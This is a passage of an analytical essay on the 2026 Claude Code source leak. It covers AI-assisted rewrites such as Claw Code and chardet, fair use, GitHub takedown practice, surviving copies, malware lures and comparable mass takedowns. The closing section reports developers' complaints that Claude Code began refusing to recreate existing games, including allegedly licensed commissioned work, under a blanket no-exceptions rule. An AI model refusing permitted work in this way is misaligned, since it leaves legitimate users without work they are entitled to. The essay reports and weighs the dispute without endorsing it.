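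Meeker writes in *The Chardet Controversy* that Blanchard released a "ground-up" rewrite under the MIT licence on 2 March 2026. The Linux news site LWN reports that he used Claude to make it. The work took roughly five days. Two days after the release, Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the licence, because their "ample exposure" to the old code meant this was not a clean-room implementation.

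In a reply quoted by Willison, Blanchard agreed that there had been no strict separation, but called the clean-room method "a means to an end, not the end itself". As other precautions, he wrote a design document, started with an empty repository and told Claude not to look at the old source. Three days after the release, the programmer Armin Ronacher, who had long wanted chardet under a different licence and admits to being biased, wrote that Blanchard had pointed Claude only to the library's public interface and its tests (Ronacher 2026). A plagiarism checker found less than 1.3% structural similarity with any earlier version.

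| | Altai's rewritten component | Chardet 7.0.0 | Claw Code in Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the new code | Eight programmers new to the component | Claude, directed by Blanchard | Codex, directed by Jin |
| Had the director or writer seen the original? | Altai kept it from the writers | Blanchard had, and Claude probably had in training | Yes, both |
| Main source for the new code | Descriptions of the required functions | Design document, interface and tests | The leaked source |
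| Comparison with the original | A court found too little protected similarity | Under 1.3% structural similarity | None published in detail |

Richard Fontana, a co-author of LGPLv3, saw no current basis for requiring the old licence because nobody had identified copyrightable material from earlier versions of the code in the new one (quoted in Willison, 2026). Meeker thinks he is probably right under copyright law. On that reasoning, Pilgrim's complaint about exposure is not enough to show copying, because exposure only makes copying possible.

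The chardet dispute does not settle the argument over Claw Code, because it never went to court and the facts were different. The old version of chardet was public under a licence that let people read and modify it. Blanchard also tried to keep the old source away from the AI during the rewrite, whereas Jin's session started with the leaked code. Jin had followed the wider debate, and a 9 March essay on whether "legal" was the same as "legitimate" in AI rewrites added to his doubts about hosting the leak.

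### Two ways to argue about Claw Code

Jin's lawyers could start by pointing out that the first Python version contained little, mostly lists of Claude Code's parts. Individual command names are too short for copyright, and a list of available tools mostly records what the program can do. The Ninth Circuit also ruled in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020) that stronger proof of access does not reduce the similarity an owner has to show, so Jin's admission that he studied the leak would not make up for a lack of shared expression.

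They might also cite the Ninth Circuit's ruling of 16 September 2026 in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), where programmers complained that the AI tools Copilot and Codex reproduced their code without attribution. The court dismissed the claim because, according to its staff's summary, the tools "create new works" instead of removing author information from existing ones. But the case concerned a separate part of the DMCA on copyright notices and credits, which Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, calls narrow. The ruling helps the rewrites very little, because a derivative work is also a new work and because the programmers were complaining about models trained on their code, not about an agent working directly from a particular program.

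Anthropic's best evidence would be the project's own description of its aims. Jin called the work a port. According to an early README for Claw Code, the Python version had come to mirror the leaked archive's top-level files, subsystem names and command lists "much more closely than before". A developer who wanted only the ideas would not need the same arrangement of files, or a command to check the rewrite against the leak. Anthropic could argue that Jin deliberately reproduced the organisation of Claude Code, and that the Python version then served as a checklist for continuing that work in Rust.

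With that evidence, Anthropic could easily prove that Jin copied something, but it would have more trouble proving that what he copied was protected. For the first Python version, it would have to rely mainly on the selection and arrangement of names, much of which a court would probably filter out as functional. The Rust version is a more serious target because it has working code that could follow the original's detailed structure, though it might equally resemble Omar's program. Someone would have to compare it with Claude Code module by module to find out.

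A text-matching tool would not be enough, because it would report almost no overlap between TypeScript and Python code even if one were a function-by-function translation of the other.

### Fair use

If a rewrite contains protected expression, its developers can still argue fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market.

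In two recent fair use cases, the Supreme Court reached different conclusions about the purpose of the use. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), Google had copied about 11,500 lines from Java, a programming platform, so that programmers could use familiar commands when writing for Android phones. It wrote its own code to carry out those commands. The Court found this to be fair use, partly because Google had used the lines on a new kind of device. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), a foundation had licensed Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince, based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, to a magazine. The Court held that the purpose of the use counted against the foundation, because both pictures were used to illustrate magazine stories about Prince and the licence was commercial.

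Claw Code's reuse of familiar command names resembles what Google did, but a close translation of the code behind those commands does not. After *Warhol*, it is also hard to call a second coding agent transformative when it does the same job as the first. The developers could point out that their program also works with other companies' models. Their stated motives would help them less, because a news report quoted on Slashdot (2026) says the programmer behind the rewrites wanted to keep the information available without risking a takedown. That is close to saying that the rewrite was meant to replace the leaked copies.

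Both sides can cite the nature of the work. Courts give functional code weaker protection than novels, but they are less willing to find fair use of unpublished material, and Anthropic never meant to publish its source code.

Dykema argues that the amount taken was "effectively the entire codebase." That is true of the leaked copies, but the first Python version was far too small to contain all of it. Determining how much the Rust version took again requires a detailed comparison with the original code.

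Dykema also expects a close rewrite to harm Anthropic's market by letting rivals skip the cost of developing a similar product. Jenkins is less certain and asks whether the project's open-source aims might outweigh its effect on subscriptions. The question is complicated because Claw Code, according to its setup instructions, does not accept a Claude subscription, so its users must pay for a model through an API key. They still pay Anthropic if they use Claude, but not if they choose an OpenAI model.

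A separate problem is that Jin had to copy the leaked source to study it, even if none of it ended up in the new program. In *Sega*, the Ninth Circuit allowed a games company to copy Sega's code to work out how to make compatible cartridges, because the company had no other way to reach the unprotected functions. It ruled similarly for the maker of a program that ran PlayStation games on ordinary computers. But both companies had started from products sold to the public. In *Atari v. Nintendo* (1992), Atari had obtained Nintendo's source from the Copyright Office under false pretences, and another appeals court held that fair use required an authorised copy.

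Jin did not deceive anyone, and Anthropic itself had distributed the source map. *Google v. Oracle* also cast doubt on whether bad faith matters to fair use at all. Whether it would count against Jin is unsettled, but that question would arise in a lawsuit, not in a takedown notice. A notice to GitHub can cover only material that GitHub hosts, and Jin kept his private study copy on his own machine.

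In the newest appeals ruling on AI and fair use, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, sided with the copyright owner. On 29 September 2026 it upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries of court decisions from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service to train a competing legal research tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'* describes the case as the first appeal over AI training and fair use. Anthropic could cite the ruling against anyone who feeds a rival's material to an AI system to build a substitute.

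The comparison has limits, because the decision does not bind courts in California and, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports, the judges took care to say it was not a generative AI case. In the trial ruling, Judge Stephanos Bibas had also distinguished *Sega* and *Google* because they involved computer code that others had to copy to reach its functions. That distinction might help someone who rewrites software. The Third Circuit's decision could also help Anthropic if other courts read merger as narrowly, because they would filter out less of a program before comparing it, and more rewrites would infringe. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says the court got merger wrong.

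Under current law, a close translation of Claude Code's human-written parts would probably not be fair use. A program that reused only Claude Code's commands and general design would probably not infringe, so it would rarely need a fair use defence, though it would have a good one.

### What GitHub would do with such a notice

GitHub would not assess any of this before acting on a notice. It warns copyright owners that code "naturally lends itself" to fair use, but leaves that judgment to them. If a notice claimed that all of Claw Code was an unauthorised derivative work, GitHub could therefore take the project offline at once. GitHub has experts review claims about broken copy protection, but not claims about derivative works, which can be just as hard to judge.

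If Anthropic objected to only some files, the maintainers would have about one business day to change them. That used to be very little time to replace part of a program, but a team with AI agents could rewrite several modules in a day. Anthropic would then have to examine the new versions and renew its complaint. If it did not respond within two weeks, GitHub would treat the notice as withdrawn. The maintainers could rewrite the files again after each revised notice.

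The maintainers could also answer with a counter notice, which would force Anthropic to sue or let the project return. In court, Anthropic would need to identify the protected expression in Claude Code, show that people wrote it, and point to where it reappeared in the rewrite. Anthropic would run little risk of liability for a false notice if it honestly believed the rewrite infringed. The greater risk is that it might lose and establish that such rewrites are lawful.

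GitHub may also now have a little more freedom to refuse takedown notices. On 25 March 2026, six days before the leak, the Supreme Court ruled for the internet provider Cox in a case about its customers' music piracy. GitHub summarised the standard for liability as "conscious, culpable conduct, not mere awareness". If that standard also applies to companies that store files, GitHub could leave a disputed rewrite online with less fear of damages. But it would still lose the certainty of the safe harbour if it ignored a valid notice, and it hasn't announced any change in how it handles notices.

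### No known notice against Claw Code

Anthropic does not appear to have tested any of this. No notice against Claw Code was publicly known by early December 2026. Gregg and Koustenis knew of no lawsuit over it on 8 April, and Jenkins found it still online at the end of that month. A July copy of the README still directed users to the project on GitHub. A successful notice would have been hard to miss, because GitHub would have replaced one of its most popular repositories with a link to the complaint. A notice that GitHub rejected, or a private letter to Jin, could have gone unreported.

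The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic had "copies and adaptations" removed. These cannot have included Claw Code, because the same account describes that rewrite as still available. The adaptations may have been forks containing altered versions of the leaked code.

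## Copies that remained after the takedowns

Copies of the leaked source remained available after the takedown of 31 March 2026. In early April, the security company Zscaler reported that the code was in hundreds of public repositories. Researchers published a detailed study of it two weeks after the leak, and another team was still working from a copy in July.

### Four meanings of containment

Containing a leak could mean:

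- erasing every copy, so that nobody outside Anthropic has the source;
- making copies hard to find, so that only determined people get one;
- keeping competitors from using the code in their products;
- keeping the ideas in the code from spreading.

Takedown notices work best for making copies hard to find, because they remove files from the public places where people look. They help erase a copy only if a host holds it. If a competitor has saved the source on its own servers, Anthropic can sue but has no host to notify. A notice also cannot remove an accurate description of how Claude Code works, because copyright does not cover ideas.

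Anthropic could also meet one of these goals without meeting another. If one copy remained on a forgotten laptop, erasure would be incomplete, but nobody would be harmed. Even if Anthropic had erased every copy by the evening of 31 March, the ideas would still have leaked if one reader had written a good summary that afternoon.

### Where verbatim copies could survive

Takedown notices could not remove copies that people had privately downloaded from GitHub or from the npm package. Anthropic could write to these people or sue them, but it would first have to identify them. At least one private copy is well documented. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents, and for Claude Code it uses a "circulated source snapshot" from March.

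Copies can also survive a takedown in software caches, which store packages so that developers can install them quickly. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) recorded in June which repositories of malicious packages written in the Go programming language had disappeared from GitHub. A month later, it requested the same packages from Go's public download service, which often still supplied them. This shows that removing a repository need not remove the package built from it, but npm is a different system, and nobody appears to have surveyed its caches for release 2.1.88.

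Anthropic could target new uploads to GitHub with takedown notices, but it had to find them one by one because they were outside the fork network of nirholas/claude-code. An uploader can also put the files in a password-protected archive, which a search for the original text will miss.

Zscaler's figure of hundreds of repositories mostly refers to copies of this kind, but it is not a careful count. The company later writes in the same article that thousands of repositories host "the leaked code or derivatives", and repeats figures of 84,000 stars and 82,000 forks that very probably belong to Claw Code. Trend Micro's count of 104 repositories is based on keywords, which do not show what a repository contains. Genuine copies clearly remained on GitHub after the takedown, but their number is unknown.

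Other code-hosting companies need separate notices. A US company that wants the safe harbour has to respond much as GitHub does, but GitHub's record of forks covers only its own site, so the copyright owner has to search each host separately. Individuals can also run their own code servers. A server outside GitHub holds a copy of one of Anthropic's published takedown notices from March 2025. Reports of Anthropic's enforcement in 2026 concern GitHub, and no notice to another code host has come to light.

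A host abroad may have no reason to care about a US safe harbour. Copyright treaties protect American works in most countries, so Anthropic could rely on local law. The European Union also requires hosts to accept notices about illegal content, and many foreign hosts honour US-style notices voluntarily. But if a host ignores a notice, the copyright owner has to sue in a foreign court, which is too slow to stop a leak.

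Copies on decentralised storage are the hardest to remove. In a typical system, participants' computers collectively store a file, and its address is calculated from its contents. Anyone who has the address can fetch the file from whichever participants are online. A copyright owner can send notices to websites that list these addresses or let ordinary browsers fetch the files, and can also pursue individual participants. But no website or participant can delete the file for everyone else, and it disappears only when the last participant stops storing it.

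*The Claude Source Code Leak* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026) reported that copies had reached decentralised platforms within hours, "beyond the practical reach of any single takedown" mechanism. The summary doesn't name the platforms or give the number of copies. The report is plausible, since uploading takes minutes, but it is weak evidence of how many people could get the code that way.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports instead that the AI rewrites persisted on decentralised platforms outside US jurisdiction. Some copies of the rewrites may have, but the best-known one stayed on GitHub, a US company to which Anthropic could have sent a notice. It survived because no known notice named it.

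### The odds of removing every copy

Removing every copy is much harder than removing most of them. Suppose a copyright owner has a 99% chance of removing each copy, and that success with one copy has no effect on the others. For 97 copies, the number of repositories Anthropic named, the chance of removing all of them is 0.99<sup>97</sup>, or about 38%. For 8,100 copies, it is about 4 in 10<sup>36</sup>.

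If the owner missed 1% of copies, on average about one of the 97 would survive, and 81 of the 8,100. To have an even chance of removing all 8,100, the owner could miss no more than about one copy in 11,700.

The result changes if the owner searches again and tries to remove whatever survived, with the same 99% chance each time:

| Rounds of removal | Chance that none of 97 copies survives | Chance that none of 8,100 copies survives |
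|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | Practically zero |
| 2 | 99% | 44% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 99% |

In practice, copies mostly survive takedowns for a reason, such as a host that ignores notices or a person who keeps the files offline, and later rounds are no more likely to remove them than the first. The calculation above assumes instead that copies survive by chance, which is why it shows repeated takedowns eventually removing every copy of even a large leak. If even one copy cannot be removed, complete erasure is impossible.

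The calculation also leaves out new copies. If people make two more copies of each survivor before the next round, 81 survivors become 243. If the average survivor leads to more than 100 new copies between rounds, the total grows even with a 99% success rate.

Assuming that copies are removed independently is also unrealistic, and it makes the owner's position look worse than it is. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories in one action. If all of them had contained the leak and had a single 99% chance of being removed together, the chance that none survived would also have been 99%. But many of those repositories held no leaked code, and the action did not cover copies outside the fork network.

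The same figures are much more encouraging if the goal is to make copies hard to find. Cutting 8,100 public copies to 81 doesn't erase the code, but it removes 99% of the places where someone might come across it.

### Later notices and later availability

No further takedown notice from Anthropic about this leak was publicly known by early December 2026. Trend Micro and Zscaler both write that Anthropic sent "notices" against copies, but they were describing the first days and may have used the plural loosely. Axios's report on the leak also mentions a takedown notice over reverse-engineered code, but that refers to an earlier episode.

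Anthropic could have sent further notices without attracting attention. A notice against a few obscure repositories would not have made the news, even though GitHub would have published it, and other hosts may not publish the notices they receive. Anthropic could also have written to users privately, as GitHub recommends under the heading "Ask Nicely First", and some users may have deleted their copies without any public record.

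Section 512 has separate rules for search engines, which can lose their safe harbour if they ignore a valid notice about a link. Anthropic could have made surviving copies harder to find by asking Google to remove links to them, but no such request is publicly known either.

Evidence of how easily people could find the code is better for April than for later months. Besides Zscaler's report, *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an academic study dated 14 April, describes its subject as "the publicly available TypeScript source code", two weeks after Anthropic had asked GitHub to remove it.

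The July study by Barbaste and colleagues is weaker evidence that copies stayed publicly available, because the team had kept its copies of the programs from an earlier edition published in April and did not need to find the leaked source again. The study shows that private copies lasted. Nobody appears to have published a regular test, such as running the same searches every week and checking the results, so it is unclear how quickly a newcomer could have found a genuine copy by the summer.

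The surviving copies also became less valuable each month as Claude Code changed, regardless of the takedowns. By July, the current version was 2.1.206, but the newest source Barbaste and colleagues could obtain was still the March snapshot. They warn that the current program may differ from their description.

### Malware posing as the leak

Some people who searched for the code found malware instead. In its first article, Trend Micro describes a group that had been distributing malware through GitHub since at least February 2026 under the names of more than 25 products, including AI tools, cryptocurrency trading programs and video generators. Trend Micro found 38 differently named archives that all led to the same malware. After the leak, the group began using Claude Code's name too.

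The main fake repository had a convincing introductory page that claimed to offer a working version rebuilt from the source map. Zscaler reports that it also promised "unlocked" enterprise features and no message limits. A visitor who followed the instructions downloaded an archive containing a Windows program named after Claude Code. When run, the program quit if it detected a security researcher's test machine. Otherwise it installed Vidar, which steals saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer.

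According to Trend Micro's *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign*, the fake repository had 838 stars and 1,060 forks on 7 April, a week after the leak, and its then-current archive had 533 downloads. Total downloads were higher, because the group had already replaced two earlier archives whose download counts are lost. Not every download led to an infection, since some people never open the file and security companies download samples too.

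GitHub had blocked one of the group's accounts by then, but the repository continued under another. Trend Micro observed that the group did this routinely throughout the campaign, opening a new account after each removal. Zscaler found another copy of the fake page under a different account, but its download button did not work.

Trend Micro confirmed malware in only two of the 104 repositories it found. The other 102 may also have contained malware, but the finding is not evidence that most supposed copies did. The malware was in archives attached to the repositories, not in npm packages. A separate attack had put malware in Axios, a popular npm package unrelated to the news site, a few hours before Shou's post. That attack endangered people who updated Claude Code through npm while the package was infected, but the package was not presented as the leaked source.

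### Whether the takedowns sent people to the fakes

A takedown could plausibly push people towards malware. News stories and social media posts link to the best-known copy. Once GitHub disables it, those links lead to a takedown notice, and readers who still want the code have to search for it. Zscaler found the fake repository near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code". With fewer genuine copies available, a fake may also rank higher.

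The takedown did not prompt the fake, however. According to Trend Micro, the first malicious archive was available from 14:05 Pacific time on 31 March, about 13 hours after Shou's post and before the press first reported disabled repositories on 1 April. The exact time may be wrong, because the same list gives another archive an end time earlier than its start time. But the group had been switching between popular product names for weeks, and a leak that drew millions of viewers gave it enough reason to switch again.

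There is no evidence on whether the takedown increased the number of victims. Measuring that would require download counts from before and after GitHub disabled the network, and Trend Micro could not recover the counts for the archives available on those days. Even with those counts, it would be hard to separate the effect of the takedown from that of the news coverage, which was growing at the same time. People also had alternatives to the fakes, since genuine copies and the first rewrites were available on GitHub.

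The fake was also advertised as having free enterprise features, which would appeal to people who wanted a paid product for nothing. A programmer curious about the source code would have little use for a Windows program. Some victims may therefore never have been looking for the copies that Anthropic had removed.

Removal could also have protected some people from malicious code. Zscaler warned that attackers could add such code to real copies of the leak and share the altered versions. Taking down copies at random would remove some of these altered versions.

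### Use by competitors

There is no public evidence that a competing company put Anthropic's leaked code into its own product. Such copying would be hard to detect in a closed-source program. But the source code of OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI was public in July, so Anthropic could search both for lines from its own code.

Barbaste and colleagues did find open imitation. Between April and July, Codex adopted Claude Code's names for hooks, which are points where users can make the agent run their own commands. It also added a tool that imports a user's Claude Code sessions and settings. OpenHands, another coding agent, added support for reading Claude Code's plugin format.

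Competitors could have copied any of these features without the leak. Users type the hook names into their own settings files, and Claude Code stores its sessions on their computers, where a competitor can study the format. The study also found that the design of all four agents from major AI companies closely matched advice Anthropic had already published between December 2024 and September 2025.

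Competitors had more to learn from Anthropic's plans. Axios considered the roadmap the real news in the leak, because it showed Anthropic was working on longer autonomous tasks, deeper memory and cooperation between agents. Once a rival has read the files, it can use that information to set its own priorities without copying any code, even if the files are later removed.

Legal caution may have limited use of the leaked code more than the takedowns did. Barbaste and colleagues mention a similar study of thirteen coding agents, Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold*, which left out Claude Code because Anthropic had not published its source. A company with products to protect has stronger reasons than a researcher to avoid the leaked code, since copying it could lead to a copyright or trade secret lawsuit.

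### How far the design had spread

By mid-April, a reader could learn how Claude Code worked without seeing the leaked code. Liu and colleagues describe a simple loop that calls the model, runs the tools the model selects and repeats. They also describe the code around that loop, which makes up most of the program and includes a permission system with seven modes, a five-stage process for shortening long conversations to fit the model's memory, and four ways for users to extend the tool.

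Some descriptions are detailed enough for a competent programmer to write a similar feature from them alone. For example, Barbaste and colleagues explain how Claude Code decides which actions to run at the same time. It treats every tool as unsafe to run alongside others unless the tool's code marks it as safe. Reading and searching files are safe, while editing files and running commands are not. If the model asks to read three files and then edit one, Claude Code can read all three together and make the edit afterwards.

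The same study includes 18 design recommendations and a 90-line example program based on its findings on the eleven agents. Readers in China had their own guides, including a 27 June article on the portal Sina that presents the leak as a public course in AI engineering. The article's author had believed that a leading AI product's advantage lay in its model, but changed their mind after reading the 512,000 lines of code.

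Security companies also spread details of the leaked code while warning their customers. Trend Micro reports that KAIROS, the unreleased background mode, is allowed to delay the user's work by at most 15 seconds in each cycle. It also reports that Claude Code could insert fake tool definitions into its traffic to spoil the data for anyone collecting it for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Competitors who know about the fakes can filter them out, so this defence loses much of its value even if every copy of the source disappears. Anthropic can restore it only by changing how it works in a later release.

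## Other mass takedowns on GitHub

GitHub took down 47,228 repositories in 2025, according to TorrentFreak. (Jenkins gives 47,288, probably a typo.) Anthropic's notice disabled 17% as many in about a day. After Anthropic cut its request to 97 repositories, the figure fell to 0.2%.

### GitHub's yearly figures

| Period | Notices | Repositories affected | Average per notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | 964 | 6,358 | 7 |
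| January to June 2024 | 1,041 | 18,472 | 18 |
| All of 2024 | Just over 2,000 | 31,151 | About 15 |
| All of 2025 | 2,661 | 47,228 | 18 |

A few huge fork networks raise the averages, so they are a poor guide to a typical notice. In the first half of 2024, the number of notices rose by 8%, while the number of repositories they covered nearly tripled. GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform* attributes most of the increase in repositories to a single takedown. That takedown was probably Nintendo's notice against Yuzu, a program for playing Nintendo Switch games on a PC, which covered 8,535 repositories.

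The pattern was similar in 2025, when August and November accounted for nearly half of the repositories taken down that year. One August notice, listed by GitHub under the name of the software company n8n, covered 9,225 repositories, about three-quarters of that month's 12,030. The network of 8,100 repositories in Anthropic's case was therefore close in size to the largest GitHub had disabled until then.

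Anthropic's retraction was more unusual than its takedown. According to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year*, users contested or senders retracted only 41 notices in 2024, which kept 103 repositories online. Anthropic's retraction alone restored about 8,000 repositories, nearly 80 times as many.

GitHub also occasionally reverses a takedown on its own judgment. In 2020 it removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, after a complaint from the US record industry's trade association, then decided that the program did not break the law and restored it. The complaint alleged circumvention of copy protection, a type of claim that GitHub's experts review. GitHub received 645 such claims in 2025, up from 63 in 2020. GitHub's *Developer policy update* attributes the 2025 record to "a few very large takedowns". Because one claim can cover a whole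 network, this would explain the rise in affected repositories better than the rise in claims.

The total for 2026 will be far higher, because one notice in November covered more than twice as many repositories as all the takedowns of 2025 combined.

### Wand-Enhancer

Wand is a "trainer", an app that gives players advantages such as infinite health in single-player games. Its free version limits how long people can use it each day, and a paid Pro version removes the limit. Wand-Enhancer, a free project on GitHub with more than 33,000 stars, altered a user's installed copy of Wand to unlock the Pro features.

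In early November 2026, the anti-piracy company Web Sheriff sent GitHub a notice on behalf of WeMod, which makes Wand. Web Sheriff claimed that the Wand-Enhancer project infringed copyright and bypassed Wand's technical protection. According to the notice, the project disabled a check for changes to Wand's code and inserted a false subscription record, so that parts of the app treated the user as a paying customer.

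Web Sheriff named four files in one repository. After reviewing several forks, it also declared that "all or most" of them infringed too, and GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of about 102,000 repositories. Van der Sar knows of no larger takedown since GitHub began publishing network sizes in 2021.

The network was so large because the developer did not offer a finished version of Wand-Enhancer to download. Users had to fork the repository and have GitHub's servers build the program from their fork, so even someone who only wanted to run it once added a repository to the network.

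GitHub says it contacted the owners of some or all of the affected repositories before disabling anything, so that they could make changes. By 11 November, the developer of the original repository had deleted the four files from the project and its history, and the repository was still online later that month with about 1,100 forks. The forks Van der Sar checked all had the updated introduction, so people had probably made them after the clean-up. At least some older forks remained disabled. Their owners could presumably have kept them online by deleting the same four files, but someone who had forked the project and forgotten about it was unlikely to react in time.

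On 20 November, the developer announced that he or she would stop working on Wand-Enhancer and directed users to a different trainer that does not advertise unlocking Pro features. WeMod therefore got more than the removal of four files, although users who had already built the program could keep their copies. It had needed several attempts. In 2024, GitHub acted at WeMod's request against another Pro unlocker and 47 forks, and an October 2026 notice targeted two other Wand-Enhancer repositories.

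### Take-Two and Grand Theft Auto VI

The US publisher Take-Two released *Grand Theft Auto VI* on 19 November 2026 for the PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series consoles, but not for PCs. Take-Two said stolen files from the Xbox version were circulating online a day later. On 21 November, a developer opened a GitHub project called Leonida, meant to convert the Xbox version into a program that runs on a PC.

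Leonida contained no game files, so users had to supply their own, according to a heise report cited in 2game.info's *GTA VIの非公式PC移植をGitHubが一斉停止 Take-Twoの通知で3,007件* (2026). Take-Two called this "intentionally misleading", arguing that a project that appeared one day after the leak and worked only with this game could hardly be meant for anything but the leaked files. It also claimed that Leonida was a derivative work and that Rockstar, the Take-Two studio behind the game, prohibited reverse engineering in its terms of service.

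Output Lag's *GTA 6's unofficial PC port lasted three days* (2026) reports that Take-Two named the main repository and said it had more than 2,900 forks. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 3,007 repositories on 24 November. GeekRadar's *Why one GTA VI takedown on GitHub covered 3,007 repositories* (2026) points out that the repository count does not measure how many people tried to play the game or how well the software worked.

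Other projects continued the work. On 1 December, GitHub published 11 more notices from Take-Two, ten of them against PC versions of the game. GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6 PC "commercial release" mentioned by Take-Two* reports that more than 7,855 repositories were affected. According to 松本 (2026), in *『GTA6』無断でのPC移植を巡りテイクツーが新たなDMCA削除要請*, about 6,100 of these belonged to two projects, VIctory and VIctory-NVIDIA, each with its own notice. VIctory-NVIDIA, a version for NVIDIA graphics cards, accounted for 3,400, according to 24 Канал's *Rockstar знищила мережу з тисяч неофіційних ПК-версій GTA 6*. Together, the two networks were twice the size of Leonida, which Take-Two had removed a week earlier.

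GeekRadar's *GTA VI's new copyright notices mention a PC release* (2026) describes two further notices, dated 3 December, which covered networks of 242 and 132 repositories. One targeted a Mac project and the other a Windows project. According to its description, nobody had verified that the Windows project could start a full game. These notices brought Take-Two's campaign to at least 11,236 repositories in ten days. The true total is probably higher, because GitHub's file numbering shows at least six Take-Two notices on 3 December. DoNews' *Take-Two 三轮DMCA投诉下架近1.39万个GitHub仓库* gives 13,892, but an AI model wrote that item and it does not explain the figure.

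Many unofficial versions were still online on 2 December, according to GamesRadar+. 凤凰网's *Take-Two出手* (2026) mentions that AnyPS5, a project that aims to run PlayStation 5 programs in general on Windows and Linux, remained accessible. Because AnyPS5 is not tied to one game, Take-Two could not use its argument against Leonida about timing and purpose.

Changing a project could also help it survive. Take-Two had sent four notices on 18 November against unofficial phone and computer versions of the previous game, *Grand Theft Auto V*. Van der Sar found in *Take-Two Targets Hundreds of GTA V Mobile Ports on GitHub* that Take-Two alleged in only one of the four that a repository hosted the game itself, a 21.2 GB download. Take-Two did not target a similar project called 5★ Port, which had gone offline in October and come back in November without the feature that let users build the app on GitHub's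 servers.

The Leonida takedown is the best available evidence of what GitHub would do with a notice against Claw Code. GitHub disabled a project that reportedly contained none of the original game files, after the game's owner claimed it was a derivative work. In the December notices, GitHub found too little information to support Take-Two's claims about circumvention, but it acted on the other copyright claims. A similar notice would probably have worked against Claw Code, at least at first. The comparison is imperfect because Leonida needed a copy of the game to work, while Claw Code runs without any of Anthropic's files.

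### Apple's iBoot leak

In February 2018, an anonymous user posted on GitHub the source code of iBoot, the program that starts an iPhone and checks that its operating system is genuine. Apple sent a takedown notice, and GitHub removed the repository within about a day of the first news reports.

The news site Motherboard reported that a low-level Apple employee had taken the code in 2016 and shared it with friends who worked on bypassing the iPhone's restrictions. Someone had also posted it on Reddit about four months before it appeared on GitHub, but few people noticed. Copies continued to circulate after the takedown.

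Apple said that the leaked iBoot code was three years old and that the security of its products did not depend on keeping source code secret. Anthropic could say something similar about Claude Code, which cannot run Claude without access to the company's models. The iBoot leak was more dangerous in one respect, because attackers could search the code for flaws in phones still in use.

In March 2023, after someone posted part of Twitter's source code on GitHub, Twitter had the code removed and obtained a subpoena requiring GitHub to identify the person who posted it and anyone who had downloaded it. Section 512 allows a copyright owner to request such a subpoena from a court clerk without first filing a lawsuit. Anthropic could have requested one to identify people who uploaded Claude Code, but no such request is publicly known.

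### How the cases compare

| | Claude Code | Wand-Enhancer | Leonida | iBoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time from posting on GitHub to takedown | About a day | Probably months | Three days | About a day after the first news reports |
| Named in the notice | 97 repositories | Four files in one repository | One repository | The posted copy |
| Repositories in the network | About 8,100 | About 102,000 | 3,007 | Not published |
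| Share of the network named | 1.2% | 0.001% | 0.03% | Unknown |
| Known removals of unrelated work | Yes, later restored | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| What survived | Other copies and Claw Code | The original, without the four files | Other PC versions | Copies elsewhere |

Anthropic's notice named a much larger share of the repositories in the network it targeted than Web Sheriff's or Take-Two's did, yet only Anthropic's takedown is known to have removed unrelated projects. The share of repositories named is therefore a poor measure of how careful a notice was. Whether the targeted repository had started its network mattered more. Wand-Enhancer and Leonida were the original repositories in their networks, whereas the leaked copy of Claude Code was a fork in an older network.

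The other two takedowns could still have caused harm that nobody reported. A fork of Wand-Enhancer could contain useful work of its own alongside the four files, and most people would not complain publicly about losing a copy they had forgotten. The main uncertainty in the Leonida case is the legal question of whether a conversion tool without game files infringes. If a court decided that it does not, GitHub would have been wrong to disable any of the 3,007 repositories.

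Quick takedowns did not eliminate the material in any of these cases. Anthropic and Apple got the posted copy removed within about a day, but other people already had the code. Take-Two stopped Leonida in three days, but the stolen game files had spread outside GitHub, so other developers could start again from them. WeMod was much slower and may have achieved the most, because the project's only maintainer decided to stop.

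These few cases are not enough to estimate how often mass takedowns go wrong. They made the news because they were large or involved famous products, and smaller takedowns may be more accurate or more effective. Even if the three recent cases were a random sample, one known error in three would be consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. A better estimate would require checking a sample of all the fork networks GitHub has disabled since 2021. Outsiders could compile the list from GitHub's published notices, but they can no longer see what the disabled forks contained.

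### Refusals built into Claude Code

Takedown notices target programs that have already been published, while an AI coding tool can refuse to help write them. Since late October 2026, developers have reported that Claude Code refuses to recreate existing games. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) describes a wave of complaints on the tool's public GitHub page. As of 1 November, Anthropic had not announced a change, and Claude Code's changelog did not mention one.

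The most detailed complaint came from the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who makes personalised digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. The owner wrote that around 27 October Anthropic's servers began instructing Claude Code to refuse such work. They objected that a blanket rule "cannot tell the difference between piracy and commissioned professional work", and asked Anthropic to target real infringement and give professionals a way to verify themselves. According to the owner, Anthropic's support bot replied that the policy had no exceptions. The owner has appealed.

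Whether this work was legitimate depends on whether the client owned the rights to the wargame or only a boxed copy. A rights holder can commission a digital version, but someone who only bought a copy may need the publisher's permission if the digital version reproduces the artwork or the text of the rules, although copyright does not protect the way a game is played. One commenter on the complaint argued that, unless the work was for the rights holders, it was no different from any other reverse-engineered version.

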